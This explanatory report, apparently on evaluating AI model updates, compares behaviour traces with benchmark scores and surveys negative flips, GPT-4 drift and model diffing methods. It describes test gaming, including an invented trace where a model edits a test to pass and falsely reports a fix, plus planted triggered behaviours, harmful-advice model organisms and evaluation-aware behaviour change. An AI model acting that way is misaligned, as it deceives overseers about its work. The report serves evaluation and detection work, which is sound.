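# Comparing the Behaviour Logs of AI Model Versions Alongside Benchmark Scores

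## Why two versions with the same score can behave differently

Trace comparison means comparing records of what two versions of an AI model did, to find differences in how they behave. It supplements an older and simpler method, the benchmark score, which sums up a model's success over a fixed set of tasks in one number. Developers can use scores to rank two versions quickly. But a score reflects only the result of each task, not what the model did to reach it, so two versions can get the same score and still behave quite differently.

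This report is mostly about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write text one small piece (a token) at a time. Developers replace these models with new versions several times a year, often under similar names. Before a new version replaces the old one, it is called a candidate model, and someone has to decide whether it is fit for release.

### What a test of a model consists of

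Much of the vocabulary appears in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A task is a single test with fixed inputs and a rule for success. Each attempt at a task is a run, which the guide calls a "trial". A grader applies the rule, and can be a piece of code, a person or another model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes SWE-bench, a widely used programming benchmark in which each task is a real issue from a software repository and automatic tests decide whether the model's code change passes. The benchmark score is the share of tasks the model passes.

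A language model by itself only produces text. To open a file or run a program, it needs a harness, which is software that gives the model instructions and tools, carries out its commands, feeds back the results, and repeats this until the model stops. A model working in a harness is called an agent. The harness has a large effect on behaviour. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) found that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 made 37% of its edits with the built-in editing tool in one harness and 92% in another. A comparison of two versions therefore has to use the same harness for both, or it will pick up differences caused by the harness rather than the models.

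A trace is the full record of one run, including the prompts, the model's replies, its tool calls, their results and, where available, its written reasoning. A transcript is a trace in readable form. Anthropic's guide distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

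An invented example illustrates what a trace contains. The task is to fix a program that miscounts the days between two dates in leap years.

1. The harness passes the model a description of the fault and access to the project folder.
2. The model searches the folder and opens the file with the date function.
3. The model runs the project's twelve tests. Eleven pass. The twelfth expects 366 days for the year 2024 and gets 365.
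4. The model writes in its reasoning that the expected value "may be out of date".
5. The model opens the test file and changes 366 to 365.
6. The model runs the tests again, and all twelve pass.
7. The model reports that it has fixed the fault.

A grader that runs the tests as the model left them counts this run as a success, although the program still miscounts leap years. A grader that first restored the original test file would count it as a failure, but its designer would have had to anticipate the trick. Someone reading the trace can see the trick in step 5 without having anticipated it.

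Reading thousands of traces by hand takes too long, so evaluators often use a judge model, a language model that labels or scores other models' traces. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical use. The judge received a claim about behaviour and two replies to the same prompt, and decided whether the claim applied more strongly to model A, model B or neither. Judge models can handle open-ended text that simple code cannot, but their verdicts vary between runs, and Anthropic's guide advises calibrating them against human graders.

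### The same score from different tasks

Suppose that a developer tests an old version and a new one on 200 tasks, and that each solves 140 of them. Both score 70%. The results task by task might look like this:

| | New version solves | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version solves** | 110 | 30 | 140 |
| **Old version fails** | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| **Total** | 140 | 60 | 200 |

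Sixty tasks, or 30% of the set, changed outcome. The new version gained thirty and lost thirty, so the score stayed the same, because the difference between two scores is the gains minus the losses. Two scores of 70% are compatible with anywhere from 0 to 60 losses. The versions could have solved the same 140 tasks, or they could have had as few as 80 in common, in which case the new version would fail 60 tasks that the old one solved.

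Now suppose that someone reads the traces of the 110 tasks that both versions solved, and finds that in 11 of them the new version edited the tests instead of fixing the program, as in the leap-year example. The old version never did so. No score contains this fact, and neither does the table, which files all 11 under shared successes. If the developer counted them as failures, the new version would drop to 129 tasks, or 64.5%, and that assumes its 30 new successes are honest ones. (How often agents really cheat in runs that count as successes is something that large collections of logs can measure.)

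Failures can mislead too. Anthropic's guide describes a run in which its model Opus 4.5 had to handle a flight booking under an airline's policy. The model found a loophole that got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen, but the grader marked the run as a failure. The guide presents this as a point in the model's favour. An airline might well disagree, and would probably want to know about the behaviour before using the new version with customers.

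There is good evidence that real agents with equal scores work differently. Badertdinov and Golubev collected 143,209 traces of coding agents and picked out 60 pairs of agents that ran in the same harness, used different models and had success rates within one percentage point of each other. They compared each pair on six measures, such as the number of actions, the share of actions spent exploring the code and how often the agent ran tests. All 60 pairs differed reliably on at least two measures, and 97% differed on at least three. To find out how much of this was chance, they also split each agent's runs into halves and compared the halves. Under 1% of those comparisons showed differences on three or more measures.

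Most of those pairs are not an old version and its successor, and two agents with the same overall success rate may have solved different tasks, so some of the contrast may come from the tasks. But the same study also compares models within a single product line. Under one harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 24.4 actions per task, while the later GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8. A user who watches the agent work or pays per action would notice that difference.

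Kempf and colleagues point out that a fixed evaluation can detect only what its designers built it to measure. A developer that writes a test for each behaviour it cares about, including test-editing, can therefore still miss changes it didn't anticipate. Their comparison of two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite found that the share of replies with a table rose from 0.7% in the stable release to 13.9% in a preview, a change nobody had documented. This change was harmless enough, but no one had a benchmark for it, and the same could be true of a harmful change.

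### Negative flips

The distinction between gains and losses has a history that predates chatbots. In software engineering, a regression is something that worked before an update and does not work after it. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, carried the idea over to image classifiers, programs that assign a label to a picture. They called a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip, and defined a rate for it:

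negative flip rate = (cases the old model got right and the new model gets wrong) ÷ (all cases)

A positive flip is the reverse. In the 200-task example, the negative flip rate is 30 ÷ 200, or 15%.

Yan and colleagues' motivating case was software that manages a photo collection. Someone installs a "new and improved" version, and it mislabels pictures that the old version labelled correctly. The average number of errors may well have fallen, but each new mistake on an old photo feels like a step backward. People rely on the things that already work and have often found a way round the things that don't, so a loss hurts them more than an equal gain helps. New mistakes can also disrupt other software that uses the model's output as its input. Yan and colleagues thought this was why companies updated their trained models only sporadically, despite the steady improvements researchers reported.

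Two copies of one image classifier, which differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training, both reached 78.3% accuracy but disagreed on 10.4% of the images. This implies a negative flip rate of about 5.2% when one copy replaces the other. Negative flips also occur when accuracy improves. Replacing AlexNet with a far more accurate classifier still produced them on 3% of images.

The paper's relative negative flip rate helps show how high 15% is. It divides the raw rate by the old model's accuracy times the new model's error rate. That product is the rate one would expect if the two models' mistakes were independent. In the 200-task example it is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%, which is 42 negative flips. The example has 30, so its relative rate is 71%. Yan and colleagues got a relative rate of about 30% when they trained a smaller image classifier twice without any special treatment.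 By this measure, the two invented versions have much less in common than two trainings of that classifier.

Developers can reduce the problem during training. Yan and colleagues added a penalty that pulled the new model towards the old one's answers, with extra weight on the cases that the old model had got right. The negative flip rate fell from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the new model's error rate rose only from 30.3% to 30.5%. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the idea to losses of robustness, where the new model still labels a sample correctly but, unlike the old model, mislabels it after someone has tampered with it.

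### Changes of outcome without a change of model

An image classifier normally gives the same picture the same label every time, but an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, which complicates the count of flips. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of their coding agents ten times on the same 500 SWE-bench tasks, without changing anything between runs. The gap between an agent's lowest and highest scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent. Some of this variation is deliberate, because language models normally pick each token with some randomness. Turning that randomness down to zero did not remove the variation, because the hardware and software that run a model also introduce small differences. Two runs typically diverge within the first few percent of their tokens, and each then continues from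 a different history.

Results on single tasks vary much more from run to run than the total score does. One agent in the study solved 63.5% of tasks on average. It solved 49.1% in all five attempts and 76.2% in at least one, so on 27% of the tasks it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

Suppose a version always solves 100 of the 200 tasks, never solves 20, and solves each of the other 80 half the time. Its expected score is 140. If the same version runs twice, each of those 80 tasks has an even chance of coming out differently the second time, so about 40 outcomes will change, roughly 20 in each direction. If the old version in the example were like this, chance alone could account for two thirds of the 60 changed outcomes. Statistical tests designed for paired results can help determine whether the remaining 20 are more than luck.

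Two models with the same best score can also differ in how consistently they reach it. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on operating business software, includes an expense reimbursement task on which two models had the same best score, 0.80. One of them, Qwen, could not repeat that result reliably over three runs. A company that processes expenses every day would care more about consistency than about the best score.

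### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known public comparison of two versions of one model appeared in July 2023. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, computer scientists at Stanford and Berkeley, gave the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. The most striking result in the first version of their paper was that GPT-4's accuracy at deciding whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Many users already suspected that the model was getting worse, and some news reports presented this as settled, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. But Zou told the magazine that it was very hard to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

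Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton examined the data and responded in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a post on AI as Normal Technology. They pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that always answered "composite" would score zero. When they also tested the models on 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always called a number prime, while the June version nearly always called it composite. They took this to mean that neither version could really do the task and that only the default answer had changed.

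When asked whether 19997 is prime, the March version listed the primes it would have to test as divisors, then stated, without doing any of the divisions, that none of them divided the number. Chen, Zaharia and Zou had presented this text as correct reasoning. Because the answer was right, a score could not have shown whether the model had done the divisions.

The revised paper added composite numbers to the test, and the drop became smaller, from 84% in March to 51% in June. If half the numbers in a test are prime, a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%, so the June figure fits the critics' account. The March figure fits it less well, since a model that called everything prime could not have reached 84% on such a test. The choice of composites may explain part of the gap. The revised set included numbers such as 16450 and 9175, whose last digits show that they are composite,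 and the March version got these right. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number with a factor below 30 to rule out such shortcuts.

The revised paper also made a better argument for a real change. The June version had largely stopped writing out its reasoning when prompted to think step by step, and the critics confirmed this in their own tests. On a new task, counting numbers with a certain arithmetical property, the average reply shrank from about 2,160 characters to 10, and accuracy fell from 84% to 35%. Because the task has many possible answers, the drop is harder to explain by a default yes or no. Still, the replies cannot show whether the model lost the ability to work through the problem or only stopped doing so.

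On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran as written fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the study had tested only whether the code ran, not whether it was correct. The June version had begun to wrap its code in formatting marks, which display it neatly in a chat window but stop it from running when a program submits the whole reply. The revised paper added a test of correctness with the extra text removed, and the June version solved 70% of the problems, compared with 52% for the March version. The score had therefore fallen by 42 points even though the code had improved. The drop still reflected a real problem, because the prompt had asked for only code and the June version no longer complied.

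Scores can also rise for reasons of this kind. In the revised paper, an agent that looked up answers in Wikipedia matched the expected answer on 1.2% of questions with the March GPT-4 and 37.8% with the June version. In one example from the paper, the March version found the right answer but wrote it in a form the harness could not read, so the harness returned an error. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a vendor's blog post, relays a more recent example from an Anthropic engineer. A newer model had started limiting how many rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a fault in the harness. After the engineer fixed the harness, much of the model's apparent improvement disappeared.

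The study includes a real case like the 200 tasks. Between March and June, GPT-3.5's accuracy on questions from the US medical licensing exam moved by less than one percentage point, yet 27.9% of its answers changed. On a set of opinion-poll questions, 27% of its answers changed. For the poll questions, the study also compared each version with itself, a check called a same-model control. The March version's answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions and the June version's on 7.0%, so randomness can account for only a fraction of the 27%.

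In an October 2023 talk on evaluating language models, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said they had found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost capability, but that its behaviour had changed in response to certain prompts. This distinction was of limited comfort to people who had built something on GPT-4, because a prompt that had taken weeks to get right could stop working overnight. Willison (2023), a software developer who doubted that GPT-4 had got worse, still asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed in "completely undocumented and mysterious ways".

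Anyone comparing two versions has to find out what changed, whether two runs of the same version would differ just as much, and whether the change matters. In GPT-4's code, the change was an added pair of formatting marks, which nobody could have guessed from the 42-point fall in its score. The marks made no difference to someone reading the code in a chat window, but they broke every program that ran GPT-4's replies directly.

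## Comparing answers to a fixed set of prompts

To discover a change like GPT-4's formatting marks, someone has to look at the replies themselves. The simplest way is to send the same prompts to the old version and the candidate model and describe how the replies differ. A person can do this for a few dozen pairs of replies. For a thousand, researchers use software in which language models do most of the reading, an approach they call model diffing. The methods in this section need only the text of the replies, so an outside tester can use them on a commercial model whose internals are secret.

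### From pairs of replies to hypotheses

Kempf and colleagues gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations between users and chatbots, and recorded one reply per prompt from each model. Their pipeline uses four steps to turn these pairs of replies into a list of claims about behaviour.

1. **Extract differences.** A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads each pair and lists the ways in which the replies differ. Each entry states which model shows a property more strongly, such as "Model A is more verbose".
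2. **Embed and cluster.** The software replaces the names "Model A" and "Model B" with a neutral placeholder. It then converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and groups the descriptions whose embeddings lie close together.
3. **Summarise each cluster.** Gemini 2.5 Flash writes one sentence that states the common theme, such as "Provides short and concise answers". This sentence is a hypothesis, and it has to be specific enough to check against new replies.
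4. **Assign a direction.** The software looks up which model each description in the cluster originally named. If at least 65% of them named the same model, the hypothesis becomes a claim that this model shows the behaviour more. Otherwise the software discards the cluster.

The placeholder in step 2 prevents the common mistake of reporting a difference that isn't consistent. Suppose 100 descriptions concern length, and 52 call model A's reply longer while 48 call model B's longer. If the names stayed in, the software might form two clusters, and each would look like a finding. With the placeholder, the descriptions form a single cluster, which step 4 discards because the near-even split shows that neither model's replies are consistently longer.

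A hypothesis may still fit only the pairs it came from. Kempf and colleagues therefore test it with the judge model described earlier, which picks model A, model B or neither for each pair. They don't tell the judge which model the hypothesis names, and the software shuffles the order of the replies in case the judge tends to pick whichever comes first. The judge checks each hypothesis on the original pairs, to discard those the data contradict, and then on replies to 500 prompts that weren't used to form the hypotheses.

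### VibeCheck, the forerunner

The pipeline follows an earlier system, *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024), which aims to measure what users mean when they say a model has a certain "vibe". *VibeCheck* defines a vibe as an axis along which two replies can differ, such as formal to friendly. GPT-4o reads small batches of paired replies and proposes axes. Two cheaper judge models then score each pair on each axis, giving 1 if model A's reply is higher, −1 if model B's is, and 0 if there is no difference or the axis does not apply. Each judge sees every pair twice with the order swapped, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as 0.

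VibeCheck drops an axis if the two judges hardly agree on it, or if its average score over all the pairs is too close to zero. It also has a loop that the newer pipeline lacks. It trains a simple classifier to predict from the scores which model wrote which reply, collects the pairs the classifier gets wrong, and asks for new axes that would distinguish the replies in those pairs. Dunlap and colleagues found that new axes no longer helped much after three to five rounds.

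The system was tested on conversations in which people had compared Meta's Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus. The classifier identified which model wrote a reply 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With ten axes written in advance, its accuracy was 72%. Llama's replies were funnier, had more formatting and said less about ethics. The same scores predicted which reply people preferred only 61% of the time, so a difference that reliably separates two models may matter little to the people who use them.

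One of their experiments compared GPT-4o with Llama 405B on mathematics problems that both models had answered correctly. These replies would get the same benchmark score, but the classifier could tell the models apart 97% of the time. Llama put its working under headings and explained even trivial steps at length. Judge models that stood in for users preferred GPT-4o's replies in 76% of cases.

### Frequency and accuracy

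Kempf and colleagues describe each hypothesis with two numbers, which they calculate on the held-out pairs:

frequency = (pairs to which the hypothesis applies) ÷ (all pairs)

accuracy = (pairs in which the judge picks the model the hypothesis names) ÷ (pairs to which the hypothesis applies)

For example, the hypothesis might be that a new version uses more tables than the old one. If the judge finds a difference in table use in 60 of the 500 pairs, it might pick the new version as the one that uses more tables in 51 of them and the old version in 9. The frequency is then 60 ÷ 500, or 12%, and the accuracy is 51 ÷ 60, or 85%. An accuracy of 50% would be no better than chance.

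Frequency and accuracy can be combined into one score by subtracting the wrong verdicts from the right ones and dividing by the number of pairs. Here that gives (51 − 9) ÷ 500, or 8.4%. The score equals frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1), which here is 0.12 × 0.7. VibeCheck's average score for an axis is a number of this kind.

Very different hypotheses can get the same combined score. Suppose a second hypothesis applies to all 500 pairs, and the judge picks the expected model in 271 and the other in 229. The margin is again 42 pairs, so the score is again 8.4%, but the frequency is now 100% and the accuracy 54.2%. The first hypothesis describes something uncommon that nearly always comes from the new version, while the second describes something common that barely distinguishes the versions. The second difference may not be real, since 500 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that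 uneven about one time in fifteen. In 60 tosses, a split as uneven as 51 to 9 would occur less than once in a million.

### A rare harmful change and a common harmless one

Kempf and colleagues tested the pipeline on a model organism, a model that researchers have deliberately given a known unusual behaviour to test detection methods. It was a small model from the Qwen family with extra training on risky financial advice. Earlier research had shown that such narrow training can also make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. The first two columns of numbers below come from the paper, and the combined score is calculated from them.

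| Hypothesis about the retrained Qwen model | Frequency | Accuracy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives much shorter replies | 82.6% | 94.2% | 73.0% |
| States false or invented facts | 39.1% | 71.3% | 16.7% |
| Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% | 3.4% |

The change in length was easy to confirm, since the average reply shrank from 495.8 tokens to 68.1. Harmful advice came up in only 17 of the 500 pairs, but in all 17 the judge attributed it to the retrained model. A developer would presumably care most about the harmful advice hypothesis, yet it has the lowest combined score of the three. VibeCheck discards any axis that scores below 5%, so a filter with that cut-off would have removed it.

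The measured frequency also depends on how the pipeline words a hypothesis. A second method, explained in the next part of this section, described the same model as giving advice that was counter-intuitive, potentially harmful or against common practice. The judge applied this broader description to 17.2% of pairs, five times the 3.4% for the narrower one, with an accuracy of 96.5%. The 3.4% is therefore the share of pairs that one judge found to fit one sentence about harm, on one set of prompts, and doesn't measure how often the model does harm.

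The comparison of two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is closer to what a developer faces, because nobody knew in advance what had changed. The hypothesis about tables applied to 11.4% of pairs, with an accuracy of 96.5%. A claim that the preview release used more headings and distinct sections applied to 87.4% of pairs, but its accuracy was 70.0%. Kempf and colleagues also counted the formatting directly, without a judge. They found the rise in tables mentioned earlier, from 0.7% to 13.9% of replies, and a rise in mathematical notation from 5.2% to 11.1%. The increase in tables is close to the judge's figure of 11.4%, which is some evidence that the judge's figures reflect real behaviour.

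Most of the other Gemini hypotheses were weaker. Their average accuracy was 63%, compared with more than 87% for models researchers had deliberately retrained. Kempf and colleagues think the differences between the two releases were subtler or depended more on context. A developer who compares successive versions will probably see results more like Gemini's than Qwen's.

Kempf and colleagues also had three language models rate how interesting each hypothesis was, on a scale from 1 to 5. The one about tables got 1.0, the lowest possible. Such ratings can help to sort a long list, but discarding hypotheses because of them would be risky, because GPT-4's formatting marks would probably have got a low rating too.

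### Reading the replies through a sparse autoencoder

The second method replaces the step in which a language model describes each pair. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool researchers developed to study the inside of language models. A language model represents each token it reads as a long list of numbers, called activations, and a single number in the list rarely corresponds to anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites this list as a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero. It is trained to keep enough information to reconstruct the original list while using few non-zero entries. As a result, each entry, called a feature, tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of dogs. To label a feature, a language model reads ten phrases that activate it and ten that do not, and describes what sets the first ten apart.

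*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) uses this tool to compare texts. Both models' replies are fed to a third model, the reader, which is Llama 3.3 70B with an autoencoder of 65,536 features. For each feature, the software calculates the share of each model's replies in which the feature is active at any point, then subtracts one share from the other. If a feature for table syntax is active in 15% of the new version's replies and 3% of the old version's, the gap is 12 points. The features with the largest gaps are relabelled, and a language model condenses the new labels into hypotheses for a judge to check. The method only needs access to the internals of the reader, so it can also compare closed models.

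Jiang and colleagues applied it to five generations of OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, on 1,000 chat prompts. Each generation gave more nuanced explanations that mentioned trade-offs. From GPT-4.1 onwards, the models ended their replies with offers of further help tailored to the conversation. The researchers also looked for features in the prompt that increasingly went together with features in the reply, and found a trend that a developer would probably not think to write a benchmark for. When asked to role-play a character, newer models were more likely to treat objects as if they were people. The researchers wrote 185 new role-play prompts to check this, and GPT-5 treated objects as people almost every time.

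Another test compared two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of which had an extra line in its instructions saying that it was being evaluated. The share of replies showing signs of structured thinking was 19 percentage points higher for that copy. A single line can produce a difference as large as many of those between models, so two versions need to be compared with the same instructions as well as the same prompts.

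Dunlap worked on both VibeCheck and the autoencoder method. Her doctoral thesis, *So What's the Vibe?* (2026), presents them as ways to address the same problem, which is that benchmarks can show that two models differ but not where or why.

Jiang and colleagues reported that their method found larger differences than two pipelines built only on language models, which also cost two to eight times as much. Their method is cheaper partly because the reader processes each reply only once, however many comparisons the reply is used in. Kempf and colleagues compared an improved language-model pipeline with an adapted version of the autoencoder method, and the two performed about equally on frequency and accuracy. Jiang and colleagues had also measured success by a combined score of the kind that Kempf and colleagues criticise. The case for the autoencoder therefore rests more on its lower cost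 and the detail it detects than on better hypotheses overall.

The two methods detect different changes. For the Gemini preview, the language-model pipeline reported more tables, while the autoencoder method reported more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that make up a table. The autoencoder method explicitly identified the increase in mathematical notation, which the other pipeline detected only indirectly. But it missed that the Qwen model's replies had become drastically shorter, perhaps because length is not a property of any particular token.

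Kempf and colleagues also changed the method to give the reader each prompt along with the reply, whereas Jiang and colleagues had given it only the replies. The prompt matters because "Yes, you should do it" means something different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?"

Kempf and colleagues also tried a method that uses the probabilities each model assigns to the next token. The software finds the points in a reply where these probabilities differ most between the two models, and has both continue from there. This requires access to the probabilities as well as the text, and it mostly found small formatting differences, such as whether a formula begins with one dollar sign or two.

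### How the choice of prompts limits the findings

If the prompts do not bring out a difference between the models, it will not appear in the replies, and no later step can recover it. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this most clearly in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. Their pipeline first sorts the prompts into groups on related subjects. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of replies and proposes one hypothesis. A second language model is given the hypothesis and a single held-out reply, without being told which model wrote it, and rates on a scale from 0 to 100 which model the reply fits better. The hypothesis passes if the scores separate the two models' replies by more than chance would explain.

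If a researcher tests 135 false hypotheses at the usual 5% threshold, about seven will pass by chance. Pope and colleagues therefore use a standard correction that limits the expected share of false findings among the accepted hypotheses to 5%.

The researchers first checked that the pipeline could find differences they had introduced deliberately. They instructed one copy of a Gemini model to adopt a persona and gave the other copy no such instruction. They tested 36 personas with four runs each, and in every run at least one hypothesis identified the persona, even though the pipeline could use only prompts about other subjects. On average, 65% of the groups of prompts revealed it. However, a persona affects nearly everything a model writes, so it is easy to detect.

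Next they compared three models with modified copies, using prompts about personality and values, prompts about common misconceptions, and incomplete passages about people and other subjects, designed to expose stereotypes. One copy had been trained to make it forget Harry Potter. For that copy, none of the 135 hypotheses from the first set of prompts passed, but about 10 of 50 from the third set did. It gave blank, vague or wrong answers more often than the original model. These side effects were mild, but a tester who had used only the first set would have found none.

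The researchers directly altered ten stored facts in another copy of the model, including one about Tirana, the capital of Albania. A conventional test, in which the model answers yes or no to statements about its personality, showed almost no change. In free text, the copy drifted towards the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and it described entertainers as political figures. It also justified harm or deception more readily. The conventional test could not detect these changes because it used only the first word of each answer.

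A hypothesis can pass without being true in every detail. Pope and colleagues point out that it only has to help the second model guess the author, and that hypotheses often combine several differences in one long sentence.

Comparing answers to everyday prompts also misses some behaviours. Kempf and colleagues tested a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is a woman, but it had so few occasions to show this in its replies to the 1,000 WildChat prompts that neither of their methods detected it. Rare behaviour is also likely to be missed. If a model does something in one reply out of a thousand on average, there is a 37% chance that the behaviour won't appear in 1,000 replies. If it appears once, a single description is unlikely to form a cluster.

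Frequency and accuracy don't measure what a pipeline misses, because they describe only the hypotheses it has proposed. To count the misses, a researcher needs to know the right answer from another source. Dunlap and colleagues used an earlier study in which 200 people had compared human answers with those of GPT-3.5. VibeCheck found most of the differences these people had found, but it missed that GPT-3.5 sometimes made up facts. Dunlap and colleagues suspect a weakness in GPT-4o, which proposed the axes and belongs to the same family of models. If they are right, a developer that uses its own models to look for faults in their successors could miss faults for the same reason.

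### Prompts that force a choice between values

A tester can write prompts likely to divide the models instead of sampling everyday conversations. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, a project led from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that made it hard to honour both values at once, plus two variants in which the user already leans towards one side. After filtering, the researchers had more than 300,000 distinct scenarios and collected replies from twelve models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

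In one scenario, an internet company asks whether it should charge poor rural communities less than wealthy cities. The values in conflict are social equity and business effectiveness. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for lower prices, while GPT-4.1 stressed the need to make a profit.

To put numbers on such contrasts, the researchers had Claude 4 Opus write a seven-step scale for each value in each scenario, from 0 for replies that strongly oppose the value to 6 for replies that strongly favour it. A judge model then matched each reply to a step. Zhang and colleagues found that asking for a number directly, without describing the steps first, often gave unreliable results. They defined disagreement by how widely the scores spread:

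disagreement = the larger of the two standard deviations, one for each value

For two versions, the standard deviation is half the gap between their scores. Suppose an old version scores 5 on social equity and a new one scores 2, while their scores on business effectiveness are 3 and 4. The standard deviations are 1.5 and 0.5, so the disagreement is 1.5, which is the threshold Zhang and colleagues set for high disagreement. Reaching that threshold requires a gap of at least three points between some pair of models, such as one between strong support and neutrality.

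More than 220,000 scenarios produced a significant difference between at least two models, and more than 70,000 divided most of the models. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers still found 9,245 scenarios in which two closely related models, Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet, disagreed strongly. On biological topics, much of the disagreement came from a separate safety filter that Anthropic had placed around Opus, which blocked even a request for a study plan in synthetic biology. As with the harness, differences in replies can come from the software around a model as well as from the model itself.

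Zhang and colleagues tested whether disagreement between models pointed to faults in a model specification, the document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave. They used three judge models to check replies from five OpenAI models against the published specification those models share. All five models failed the check in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios, compared with 5.1% of scenarios where they disagreed strongly. The rate rose from 0.7% at the lowest level of disagreement to 9.7% at the highest. If five quite different replies all break the specification, there may be no reply that satisfies it. When the researchers read the scenarios, they found requests that brought the specification's principles into conflict, such as assuming that users mean well and restricting risky information.

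Even so, in about nine out of ten scenarios at the highest level of disagreement, at least one model passed the check. High disagreement is therefore a reason to read the replies, not proof that the specification is at fault. In a summary on Anthropic's alignment blog, Zhang and colleagues add that models can differ because of their training data and methods. They also acknowledge a possible bias, since the values came from Claude's conversations and Claude models did most of the judging.

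The judges in the check against the specification often disagreed. On the same 5,000 replies, Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem in 48.1% and OpenAI's o3 in 35.5%. Agreement among the three judges was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many disagreements were about what the rules meant. In one case, a user wanted a home-schooling science curriculum without evolution or climate change. Claude 4 Sonnet faulted the reply because leaving them out sacrificed accuracy, while o3 accepted it because nothing in it was false. A single judge can also be inconsistent. Kempf and colleagues found that their judge treated the phrase "especially for women" in one travel article as an assumption about the user's sex, and nearly the same phrase in another as neutral. Someone who changes the judge between two tests could easily mistake the effect for a change in the model being tested.

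Models can also agree and still behave badly. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a breach of the specification, which requires models to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion, although its requirement for factual accuracy is a reason to refuse. Whether or not the refusals were a breach, comparing any two of these models on that prompt would have shown no difference.

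## Letting an auditing agent search for differences

A developer can catch more rare differences by enlarging a fixed set of prompts, but this is expensive. Suppose a new version gives bad advice about one medicine, and one user request in 2,000 mentions it. A sample of 20,000 requests would contain about ten that mention the medicine. The developer would have to pay for both versions to reply to every request, and for a judge model to read all 40,000 replies, and nearly all of that money would go on requests about other subjects.

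A person who noticed one odd reply about the medicine would repeat the question, ask about similar medicines and put the same questions to the old version. An auditing agent automates this kind of follow-up. It is a language model in a harness that lets it write its own prompts, send them to the models under test, read the replies and decide what to try next.

### Google DeepMind's diffing agent

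Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes a "diffing agent", an auditing agent that compares two models. The post, an informal update from the company's interpretability team, appeared on 12 June 2026 under the forum name bilalchughtai.

Each run starts from a seed prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 50 of these, most of them everyday requests such as a haiku about a rainy Monday or a way to remove a wine stain. The agent sends the seed prompt to both models and then explores with its own prompts. It can request up to five replies at a time from each model and has at most ten turns. It does not see the models' reasoning. Each prompt starts a new conversation.

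One of the seeds asks for a story about a sentient toaster. In a hypothetical run from this seed, the agent might start by collecting five stories from each version and notice that the new version has named the toaster's owner Clara three times. The agent then asks for stories about a lighthouse and a detective to see whether the name recurs. If it does, the agent asks for letters and news reports to find out whether the habit is limited to fiction. It then reports the difference and the circumstances in which it occurs.

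The agent's instructions tell it to assume that the two models are identical unless it finds strong evidence otherwise. They also warn it about randomness, small samples and looking only for confirming evidence. These warnings are necessary because five replies per model is a very small sample. Suppose the agent compares a model with itself, and half of that model's replies contain a bulleted list. In about one comparison out of nine, the number of replies with lists will differ by three or more between the two sets of five, for example four against one. An agent that isn't checking for a particular feature watches for dozens at once, so it will often see gaps this large.

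The agent has to test a difference on new prompts and look for counterexamples before reporting it. If no difference passes these tests, the agent has to report that it found none, which the instructions describe as a valid outcome. Without that option, the agent would report a difference on every run, even if the models didn't differ.

### Tests with known answers

The simplest test of a diffing agent is to have it compare a model with itself, so any difference it reports is false. Google DeepMind says the rate of false reports in this test is generally low. The team expects that having one agent propose differences and another check them could reduce that rate substantially.

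An agent that never reported anything would also pass that test, so the researchers planted differences for it to find. They gave one copy of a model a secret instruction that applied only under a certain condition, or trigger. The three behaviours were replying in French, avoiding the letter "e", and writing British rather than American English. The researchers paired each behaviour with each of seven triggers and did 50 runs for each of the 21 combinations.

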